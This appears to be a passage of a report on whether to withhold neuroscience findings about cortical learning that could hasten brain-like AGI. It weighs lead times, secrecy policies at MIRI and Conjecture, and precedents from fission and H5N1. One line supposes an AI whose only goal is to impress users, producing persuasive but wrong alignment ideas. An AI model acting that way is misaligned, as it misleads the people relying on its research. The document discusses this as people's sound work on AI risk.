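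The best evidence would come from discoveries that neuroscientists understood well enough for engineers to try. Engineers successfully used the layered organisation of the visual cortex. Neurons also often send signals back towards the cells that they receive signals from, but according to the survey, numerous attempts to exploit this feedback in deep learning have had limited success. That somewhat supports the sceptics. However, engineers still don't know how the brain uses feedback to learn, so these results may only show that one part of the design is not much use without the rest.

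Rich companies have also tried to use ideas from the brain before. Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind on the principle that understanding the brain and building intelligent machines were a single project. Intel and IBM have invested in brain-like chips. Vicarious, which Dileep George co-founded in 2010 to build AI on principles from the cortex, never reached general intelligence, and an Alphabet company bought it in 2022. The claim that Flourish's $500 million changes everything therefore requires a reason to expect Flourish to succeed where these companies did not.

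The strongest argument for Flourish is that it has better tools than Vicarious had. Researchers can now map wiring and record neural activity on a scale that was impossible when Vicarious started, and AI is helping them analyse the results. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (The Transmitter, 2026) also suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term. If so, the influence that has mainly run from AI to neuroscience could eventually lead to more influence in the other direction.

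Past experience is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary neuroscience papers, which AI developers will probably never use. It is a much weaker guide to how they would respond to a complete and testable account of how the cortex learns, because nobody has ever published one. Flourish may provide some evidence before anyone does. If it releases a model that keeps learning by a mechanism its laboratory found in the cortex, and the model does worse when engineers replace that mechanism with a standard one, other companies will probably start reading neuroscience papers much more closely.

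## How much time would withholding a finding buy?

Even if an AI company would use a finding about the cortex, keeping it secret only postpones the day when the company learns of it from someone else. A researcher deciding whether to publish can make a rough estimate of what she would be giving away:

expected acceleration ≈ (chance that developers use the finding) × (chance that it removes a real bottleneck) × (lead time)

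The acceleration is how much sooner AGI arrives because she published. The lead time is how long the finding would have stayed unknown if she had not published it. The middle factor accounts for the possibility that a company adopts her idea but still has to wait for something else, such as a second discovery or cheaper chips.

The table applies the formula to four hypothetical findings, and all the numbers are invented.

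| Hypothetical finding | Chance of use | Chance it removes a bottleneck | Lead time | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 years | About two months |
| Ordinary, with a rival close behind | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 months | About 11 days |
| Last missing piece | 0.9 | 1 | 3 years | About 2.7 years |
| Last missing piece, with a rival close behind | 0.9 | 1 | 6 months | About 5 months |

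The researcher then has to compare the acceleration with how much sooner safety work would finish if she shared the finding. If sharing it would save 20 safety researchers a month each, that is 20 person-months of work, but safety work would finish only one month sooner. For an ordinary finding with a rival close behind, she should publish, because a month is longer than the 11 days of acceleration. If the lead time is three years, she should withhold it.

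Even a two-month acceleration can matter. Suppose that safety research is equally likely to finish on any date from ten years before AGI to ten years after it. The chance that bringing AGI forward by 66 days makes safety research finish too late is then 66 in 7,305, or 0.9%. That is a large risk for one blog post to add if finishing late results in a catastrophe.

The two months are also an average. An ordinary finding with a three-year lead time has a 94% chance of changing nothing and a 6% chance of bringing AGI forward by the full three years.

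### When several pieces are missing

The formula treats each finding separately, but the effect of publishing one can depend on the others. Suppose that brain-like AGI requires two more discoveries, A and B, and that without her help other people would find A in three years and B in ten. Publishing A today doesn't bring AGI forward, because developers will still be waiting for B. If others would find B in one year instead of ten, publishing A brings AGI forward by two years. And if nobody can start looking for B until they know A, publishing A also brings B forward by three years, even though A is useless on its own.

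Careful researchers can also accelerate AGI together when none of them would do so alone. For example, three researchers might each hold one of the three missing pieces, all with lead times of three years. Each correctly calculates that publishing only her piece would not accelerate AGI, because the other two would still be missing. But if all three publish, AGI arrives three years sooner. Any of them could see the danger if she knew what the others had, but secrecy makes that harder to find out.

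Readers of Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) disagreed about whether the pieces of the brain's algorithm would be useful on their own. One argued that they must be, because evolution works by small changes and keeps those that help. Another compared the brain to a modern steam engine, which engineers developed gradually from cruder engines that worked. Someone who took a modern engine apart and copied it piece by piece might still have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

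Neuroscientists who study an adult cortex are like the person copying the engine. They may publish many correct findings that don't help AI developers until one more finding makes all of them useful. A developer's lack of interest in the early findings would therefore be poor evidence that they were harmless.

### Safety work that nobody can hurry

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objects to comparing alignment progress and capabilities progress in person-years. He occasionally hears researchers defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he argues that such work usually does more harm than good, because some alignment problems take a long time however many people work on them.

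His example is an alignment problem that requires 1,000 person-years of research. Separate five-year tasks make up 900 of those person-years, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years belong to four problems that each take 25 years because every step depends on the one before. Different people can work on the four problems at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

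If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the safety research. Suppose that someone publishes a finding that completes all 900 person-years of divisible work at once, but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI would then arrive in 24 years, a year before the four long problems are solved.

A month saved by sharing a finding makes the whole project finish a month sooner only if it comes off the longest chain of dependent steps. In Byrnes's programme, for example, someone has to work out how the hypothalamus produces a social drive before anyone can turn it into a reward function and test it. Sharing a finding about the cortex might make those tests much better without letting them start any sooner.

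Soares also thinks that alignment researchers rarely "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Talented newcomers tend to start a new line of research instead of joining an existing one. If only one approach in twenty will work, more people trying different approaches makes it more likely that somebody picks the right one, but that person still needs years to complete it.

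The 25 years is an assumption, and nobody has shown that alignment contains a problem of that kind. If it does and AGI is only five years away, two months of silence won't help either. Soares's argument is strongest when safety research is likely to finish close to the deadline, but we can't tell from it whether that is the case.

One reader of the note warned that people can reach whatever conclusion they like about whether a project does more good than harm, and that they will want to conclude their own project is worthwhile. The acceleration formula has the same weakness, because a researcher who wants to publish can justify it by assuming a short lead time.

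### How soon would someone else find it?

Sociologists have collected evidence relevant to lead times for a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus and the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. They wanted to know whether inventions are inevitable once a society has the necessary knowledge.

Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 such cases. The discoveries came within a year of each other in 20% of them, within two years in another 18%, and at least ten years apart in 34%. A researcher who knew nothing else about her finding might therefore guess that a lead time of less than two years is about as likely as one of ten years or more.

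The list omits discoveries that nobody repeated, which makes lead times look shorter than they are. It may also match discoveries that were not the same. The economist Don Patinkin argued in 1983 that a scientist has made a discovery only if it is the central message of the work, not a remark that later readers recognise as important. By his standard, fewer discoveries are simultaneous, and rivals are further behind than they appear.

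Modern records have a different bias, because once one team publishes, others usually read the paper and stop looking. The records still show when two teams were close to the same finding, but nobody learns how long a team that was years behind would have needed.

#### Discoveries that people did keep secret

Cryptography is a better test because governments and companies have withheld discoveries that outsiders later made independently. At GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, James Ellis worked out by 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, four years before Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented essentially the same one at MIT. Britain did not reveal its work until 1997.

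IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for longer, about 16 years. This technique attacks ciphers by studying how small changes to a message affect the encrypted version. IBM's researchers knew about it by 1974, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990.

These lead times may overstate how much time withholding a neuroscience finding would buy, because few people outside governments studied cryptography in the early 1970s. Far more people study the brain today, and Flourish has $500 million to spend looking for the brain's core algorithm.

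#### When a discovery is ripe

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, shows how quickly a lead time can shrink. It works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and hardly anyone noticed. In 1985 and 1986, David Parker, Yann LeCun and a group that included David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton all published versions of it. Keeping the method secret in 1974 might have delayed the field by a decade, but doing so in 1985 would have delayed it by a few months.

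A simple model captures part of this. If n groups are looking for a finding, and each has a yearly rate q of making it, the average wait until one of them succeeds is:

average lead time = 1 / (n × q)

With ten groups, each with a rate of 0.05 a year, withholding the finding delays its discovery by two years on average. The delay falls to one year if the number of groups doubles or each group works twice as fast. The model assumes a constant rate, but the rate was not constant for backpropagation. A researcher using the model should check for recent changes that could raise the rate, such as a new brain map, a faster computer or a well-funded competitor.

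Byrnes thinks important ideas can go undiscovered for a long time even when they would be profitable. He admits in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare among highly profitable technologies. His examples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat from 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These cases show that such delays are possible, but they are little evidence of how common the delays are.

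*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports Chollet's remark that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet, an AI researcher who doubts that language models alone lead to AGI, blamed OpenAI both for causing companies to stop publishing their best research and for drawing attention away from other approaches. If he is right about publishing, secrecy across an industry can delay AGI by years. But he did not separate the two causes, and a single researcher who withholds one idea has much less influence than several companies that withhold nearly everything.

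### Rediscovery by AI

The history of discovery is a poor guide if AI does much of the searching. Computers have already found learning rules without help from neuroscience. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google ran an evolutionary search that assembled programs from basic mathematical operations. It started with empty programs and eventually produced small neural networks that learned by backpropagation. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, also at Google, used a related search to find Lion, a training rule that needs less memory than the popular methods people had designed.

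In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a population of programs play games using a learning rule supplied by a neural network, then adjusted that network so that the programs would score higher. The resulting rule outperformed the leading human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on games not used to discover it.

None of these rules gave a program human-level intelligence, and there is no reason to think that any of them is the cortex's rule. But a developer only needs a rule that works, whether or not the cortex uses it. Each such search adds one to n, the number of groups in the lead-time model, and a computer can test thousands of candidate rules in the time a laboratory takes to train a few mice.

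#### How much faster is research?

METR recently estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone sped up progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate.

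If the search for the cortex's learning rule sped up by the same factor, a lead time of three years would shrink to about 21 months. With the invented chances of 0.2 and 0.3, the expected acceleration from publishing would fall from 66 days to 39.

But the figure of 1.7 comes from one company's AI research and may not apply to neuroscience. AI is strongest where it can check its own answers quickly, as in proofs and programming. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between these clean tasks and messy practical work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Studying how a mouse's synapses change as it learns is messy work, and faster computers don't shorten the time the mouse takes to learn.

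Lead times should therefore shrink more for theories that someone could work out from published papers than for results that require new experiments. Byrnes works mainly from other people's experiments, so an AI system with access to the same papers might be able to repeat his reasoning. A laboratory with unpublished recordings of the cortex would be able to keep its findings secret for longer.

#### Does this make silence less valuable?

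AI can shorten the delay gained by withholding a finding, but it can also help safety researchers do more in that time. If AI doubles the speed of both safety research and the search for learning rules, a three-year delay shrinks to 18 months, in which safety researchers can still do what used to take three years. If it makes the search ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, the delay shrinks to about 3.6 months, enough for about seven months of safety work at the old pace.

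The second case seems more likely. A developer can test a learning rule by running it and measuring the score, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether an alignment plan will work on a superintelligence. Byrnes argues that people are easily impressed by incorrect alignment ideas, so an AI whose only goal was to impress its users could produce many such ideas.

Some work will also remain sequential. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers cases where limits on parallel research slow or prevent a technological explosion, even after AI has automated research and development. It adds that AIs doing research might improve their judgement about what to try much faster than people can. Such limits could hold back capabilities as well as alignment, which would lengthen lead times again.

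AI also changes the chance that developers use a finding. Today an engineer will probably never see an obscure post about the cortex, and Leo Gao argued that she would ignore it if she did. A company with thousands of AI agents could have them read every neuroscience paper and test the promising ideas. If this raised the chance of use from 0.2 to 0.6 while the lead time fell from three years to one, the expected acceleration would still be 66 days (0.6 × 0.3 × 1 year). So rapid rediscovery by AI is not enough to show that publishing has become harmless.

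### How far one insight could take a developer

The formula measures when AGI arrives, but a single insight could also affect how suddenly it arrives. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that developers of brain-like AI will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence. He expects this to take between zero and two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, estimates that the same progress would take millions of person-years of work.

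He has several reasons:

- The cortex shows that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce science, companies and spacecraft, so developers should not need a separate invention for each ability.
- Language models become useful early by imitating people, whereas a brain-like AI has to work things out from the start. Most of the difficulty therefore comes before it does anything impressive.
- Once a program works at a human level, developers can make it larger, run it faster and copy it.
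- He cannot think of an obstacle that would let such an AI do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence for years.

Byrnes also describes a "neuroscience overhang". Scientists have published something like 100,000 detailed papers on how the brain works. Few are useful to AI developers now, because nobody knows how the details fit together. He expects that once people understand broadly how the brain works, developers who get stuck will be able to look up the brain's solution in these papers.

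If he is right, most of the danger comes from publishing the outline. Developers already have so many details that withholding one more would accomplish little, unless that detail revealed the outline. But every published detail also adds to the overhang, so its chance of use may be close to zero this year and close to one the year after somebody finds the core idea. A researcher who uses only today's chance in the formula will underestimate the risk.

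Secrecy would gain much less time at that late stage. Byrnes thinks a leading group could deliberately slow down only if it had a large lead and kept its algorithms extremely well hidden. He expects even this to extend the final period by "months, at best". He thinks the period before anyone takes brain-like AI seriously matters much more, both for withholding findings and for preparing.

#### Greenblatt's reply

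Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that developers will have a weaker version of any new kind of AI before they have a complete one. He said they will probably combine it with language models, so its benefits will arrive more gradually, and that it will work first on huge computers. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

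Greenblatt does not think a simple core implies quick progress. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to get them to their current level. Improving efficiency might be the slow part for brain-like AI. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime, and each improvement would take work.

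The two also draw different lessons from games. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero needed little extra research to go from skilled to superhuman. Greenblatt replies that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill, and that the last part of that progress takes a lot of computation. From AlphaZero's record, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computation raised its skill by two to four standard deviations, a measure of how much players differ from one another. He concludes that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

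For future AI at the level of top experts, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the whole climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks it will be almost finished by the time it can do something that language models cannot. He also doubts that developers could attach parts of the brain's method to a language model, because they already know about the useful parts other than the cortex, such as temporal-difference learning. Adding imitation might even do harm, because a program built to imitate would learn to repeat a confusing remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would.

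He compares language models to the older Go programs and brain-like AI to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the best human players. Greenblatt noticed that this comparison supports his own view, because the older programs played quite well. By analogy, language models would automate a large share of human work before anything replaced them, so brain-like AI would not appear in a world like today's.

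Experiments cannot yet settle the question, since nobody has a brain-like AI that does anything language models can't. Greenblatt's account has more precedents, because most technologies improve through a series of mediocre versions. But if developers mix methods, as he predicts, they can use early findings more easily. On his view, a paper about one part of the cortex is more likely to improve somebody's product soon, though it should bring AGI forward by less. On Byrnes's view, the same paper would probably have no effect for years and might then matter a great deal.

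### If language models get there first

All of this assumes that nobody reaches AGI by another method before the withheld finding becomes known. Byrnes and the AI Futures Project disagree sharply about that assumption. Byrnes says brain-like AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away and that language models will never reach superintelligence. In the 4 December 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he repeats that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

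Lifland and colleagues think an AI better than a team of the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They rely mainly on METR's estimate, which they checked against several simple extrapolations. Most of these gave 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and the slowest gave mid-2028.

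These forecasts have moved quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. In his model, the speed-up that the group now thinks has already happened had less than a 4% chance. A researcher who decided based only on the August forecast might have had to reconsider in November.

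Views between the two are possible. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the need for a new paradigm as a matter of degree. It places AI methods on a family tree that includes multi-layer neural networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017) and chatbots trained with human feedback (2022). An AGI that branched off in 2017 would share most of its design with today's models and might need only a few more insights, while one that branched off in 1967 would need many more. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) raises another possibility, that transformers never become transformative AI but help people find something better within two to ten years.

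Byrnes expects language models to help with that search only in the way other research tools do. One of his critics argued that if language models stall, there is no compelling reason to expect a replacement within ten years, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's core algorithm for a long time. Another critic put the chance of AGI within ten years of such a stall at about 20%, partly because computing is getting cheaper. The same critic estimated that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs $200,000 and will cost about $30,000 in five years.

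#### What each forecast implies

If the AI Futures Project is right, a finding made in December 2026 cannot have a lead time much longer than the wait for superhuman AI researchers, who could look for it themselves. If they arrived in a year and found it almost immediately, a lead time of three years would shrink to one, and the expected acceleration in the ordinary case would fall from 66 days to 22. The chance that companies would use the finding should fall too, because they would have little time to turn a theory of the cortex into software. Publishing would also help safety research less, unless the finding applied to language models.

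A longer wait for AGI gives safety researchers more time to use what they learn, but it does not necessarily make secrecy more valuable. If brain-like AGI is 25 years away, somebody else will probably make most of today's findings long before then, so withholding one will delay AGI only if later discoveries have to build on it. If brain-like AGI is five years away, a finding with a lead time of three years is more likely to be among the last ones needed to build it. The difference between 5 and 25 years therefore matters when deciding whether to withhold a finding, although Byrnes writes that it is not very relevant to his own decisions.

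Withholding a finding would buy more time if AI development were deliberately slowed. Lifland and colleagues urge AI companies to pause or slow frontier development, and governments could enforce a pause by monitoring large data centres. Withholding would then delay the finding for as long as human researchers took to rediscover it, since no superhuman AI researchers would be on the way to do so sooner. A pause on language models would also give safety researchers time, which a published account of how the cortex learns could take away. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a brain-like AGI once they knew how, because it would need so little computing power, so monitoring large data centres might not stop them.

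## How researchers decide what to withhold, and what it costs them

A researcher who withholds a finding still has to decide whom she can tell, how long to wait, and what to say when colleagues ask about her work. Byrnes makes these decisions for himself and leaves most details of the brain's learning algorithms out of his writing. Two AI safety organisations have tried to write rules for their whole staff.

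### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. He explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* that results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. At the time, MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent that would be easier to understand and align.

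Soares used two analogies to explain why he could not tell whether such research was safe to share. Interval arithmetic calculates with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers, so a length between 2 and 3 metres plus one between 4 and 6 metres is between 6 and 9 metres. This makes answers more trustworthy without making computers faster, and Soares thought that if MIRI's results were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but the inventors of modern machine learning relied on it heavily. Soares thought it was very difficult to tell in advance which of the two a new idea would resemble, so he favoured caution and "potentially very long delays".

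He also wanted MIRI's researchers to think more freely. Many had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered. They reported that their discussions ranged more widely on closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues and put off considering its dangers until they wanted to release it. Unlike Byrnes, who avoids a whole subject, MIRI used secrecy to explore more ideas.

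Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and raise money. He called these drawbacks substantial but thought outsiders would lose little at first. He compared MIRI's early work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce the observations to a few equations.

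In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outside researchers could not help him find out, because MIRI never published the equations or other technical details.

Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most research this ambitious fails and MIRI's earlier public work had not solved alignment either. Donors still gave the institute about $6.4 million in 2020, so secrecy did not cut off its funding.

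MIRI has since moved towards work that depends on explaining ideas publicly. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The institute wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It also planned to expand its research team, partly to explain its results better.

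### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture is a London company that Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded in late 2021 to work on alignment. Leahy had previously led EleutherAI, a group that develops AI in public. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), on which Byrnes and others commented before publication, sorts projects into three levels:

- **Secret:** only people named on a written list may know about the project.
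- **Private:** members of particular groups may know, such as the staff of another safety organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Any new technical project that might conceivably improve AI's capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to everything. Making a private project public required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, as trusted outsiders. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including senior managers, would lose their job.

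The policy covered Conjecture's interests as well as its discoveries. Staff were not to reveal that they were using a published technique to train networks faster, or even that they were interested in one, because doing so might create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Conjecture used a calculation to justify keeping secrets from its own staff. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. That chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

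Secrecy was also hard on the staff. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and would normally have talked to them about work. Conjecture noted that a stressed or isolated employee was more likely to leak. It considered giving people on secret projects some open work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project but not the details.

In 2023 two anonymous critics assessed Conjecture in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. By then the company was trying to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps. The critics found the plan hard to evaluate because the company was withholding the details, and suggested that it share them with a small group of trusted researchers. They also worried that the policy gave Leahy too much power, and that employees who knew only about their own projects might not realise if the company was making AI more dangerous. According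 to Conjecture, many people had praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one.

Conjecture continued to publicise its general direction. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out its plans for 2025 and beyond. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy ever prevented a dangerous leak, because a company that kept a dangerous secret would look the same as one that had none.

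| | Byrnes | MIRI | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Byrnes | Staff, case by case | Project members, Leahy and trusted outsiders |
| What do they withhold? | Details of how the brain learns | Most results | Anything that might speed up AGI |
| From whom? | The public | People outside MIRI | Outsiders, and colleagues who do not need to know |
| For how long? | Until safety research is much further along | Possibly many years | Until the people responsible agree to release it |

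### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Physicists faced a similar decision before the Second World War. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium, a much lighter element, after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Physicists soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction could power a bomb if each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei.

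In February 1939, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and suggested that physicists keep quiet if they found that splitting uranium released neutrons. Both men's groups found these neutrons in March, and Joliot's group published at once. Szilard then tried to stop everyone from publishing the average number of neutrons released per split. He persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to hold back results from New York, and British physicists were willing to cooperate, but Joliot refused. The New York physicists then published their results, and Joliot's group reported its estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split on 22 April. That same week, two German scientists told their country's War Office that nuclear physics might lead to an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

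Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. He talked Fermi out of publishing a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to wait. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so that its authors could claim credit when it appeared after the war.

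In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. Germany's reactor project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's unpublished result might have exposed the mistake. But historians disagree about how much it mattered that he withheld it, because German officials learned that purer graphite might work and considered it too expensive.

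Withholding research can also give information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011–12

By early 2012, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately created viruses that carried H5N1 genes and spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both teams, who sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

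That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not compel them to do so. Defenders of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds and poultry. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

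The proposal to publish only part of the papers failed largely because nobody had a workable way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mainly by flu experts, recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March, supporting Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his final paper abroad. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

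The argument about publication began only after the scientists had done the experiments and many people knew the results. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy to review certain dangerous research it funded, so that officials could discuss the risks with scientists earlier.

### How brain research differs

Szilard needed the cooperation of a few laboratories, and the US government funded both H5N1 teams. Withholding findings about the cortex would be harder.

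| | Fission | H5N1 | How the cortex learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many groups could make the discovery? | A handful in early 1939 | Few | Perhaps thousands, including people working only from published papers |
| What else would someone need to do harm? | Uranium and a large industry | Virus samples or the means to make them, and laboratory skill | Computers, and possibly not many |
| Who could restrain publication? | Journals, and later wartime governments | Funders, journals and one government's export office | Individual funders or employers, but nobody for the whole field |
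| How could researchers recognise the danger? | By counting neutrons | By watching the virus spread | Perhaps only by building the AI |

The last difference is probably the most important. If each fission releases more than one neutron on average, a chain reaction may be possible, so physicists could learn from one measurement that their subject had become dangerous. A neuroscientist would have no comparable measurement to show that she had found the missing part of a powerful learning algorithm. The physicists were also worried about an obvious enemy, and many had fled fascism, but even they could not persuade Joliot to stop publishing.

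Most AI developers do not regard each other's discoveries as weapons, and a journal that rejected a paper on the cortex could not stop its authors from posting it online. But large brain maps are closer to the earlier cases because, unlike new theories of the cortex, they require expensive microscopes and years of funding. A few funders could therefore insist on a review before anyone starts mapping.

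### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot's refusal illustrates a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises in a group of well-intentioned people when any of them can act alone and each judges independently whether an action would do more good than harm. The person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the action's benefits, so a harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows.

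Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and each researcher who knows it has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of n researchers publishes is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The chance that at least one researcher publishes the finding is 10% for one researcher, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. One optimistic researcher in a group of ten can publish it even if the other nine are careful. Conjecture used the same arithmetic for leaks, but here nobody breaks a promise or makes a careless mistake.

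Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by holding a vote. If six of the ten researchers had to favour publication, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, but safety researchers often read the same essays and have the same friends, so several could easily make the same mistake. A vote also cannot include researchers who make the discovery later and never hear about the vote.

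Conjecture requires every member of a project to agree before publishing. This prevents one overly optimistic member from releasing harmful work, but it also lets one overly pessimistic member block useful work. If publication would do more good than harm, and each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

Researchers also disagree about what they owe to a colleague who confides in them. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that people keep information to themselves if the person who told them thinks it is dangerous to share, even if they disagree. ("Exfohazard" means information that is dangerous to let out.) The essay points out that people usually know they need permission to repeat a personal secret. But if they think the only reason for a secret is some outside danger,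 they may feel free to repeat it once they decide the danger isn't real.

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues instead that people should publish known hazards after first warning those who could reduce the danger. Its author identifies as an "infopandora", someone who releases hazardous information, and compares people who hoard it to black holes that keep growing. Computer security researchers often do something similar to what the author proposes, giving a company perhaps 90 days to repair a flaw before they reveal it. But a company can fix software, whereas nobody knows how to make the world safe for a powerful brain-like learning algorithm, and finding out would take longer than 90 days.

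### Arguments that nobody can check

Withholding research can also hide evidence about whether withholding it is justified. Jacob Cannell argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that AI is unlikely to go from human ability to vastly greater ability within days or hours. Cannell, who has studied neuroscience, deep learning and computer hardware, wrote that he could not reveal all his evidence because gathering it was "rather indistinguishable from searching for the design of AGI itself".

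Readers can check much of what he did reveal. He estimated that a machine would need between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations to learn what a person learns in about three decades. He assumed the world had about a million high-end AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together, the chips could do the training in at most 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Readers who disagree with his chip count can redo the calculation with their own.

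But Cannell thought most of the uncertainty was about software. In a footnote, he said he had found ways to improve efficiency by perhaps a few factors of ten, and that developers would need much of these gains just to reach powerful AGI. If so, little would remain for the AGI to find later. If developers could reach AGI without them, the AGI might discover them itself and quickly become far more capable. Readers would need to see the improvements to tell which is more likely, so the evidence he withheld bears on the central question.

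Cannell recognised that Yudkowsky, who expects a much faster takeoff, has the same difficulty. A detailed design for a rapidly self-improving AI would be the best evidence that one is possible, but someone might use the design to build it. Cannell asked for better public arguments that would not noticeably increase the danger.

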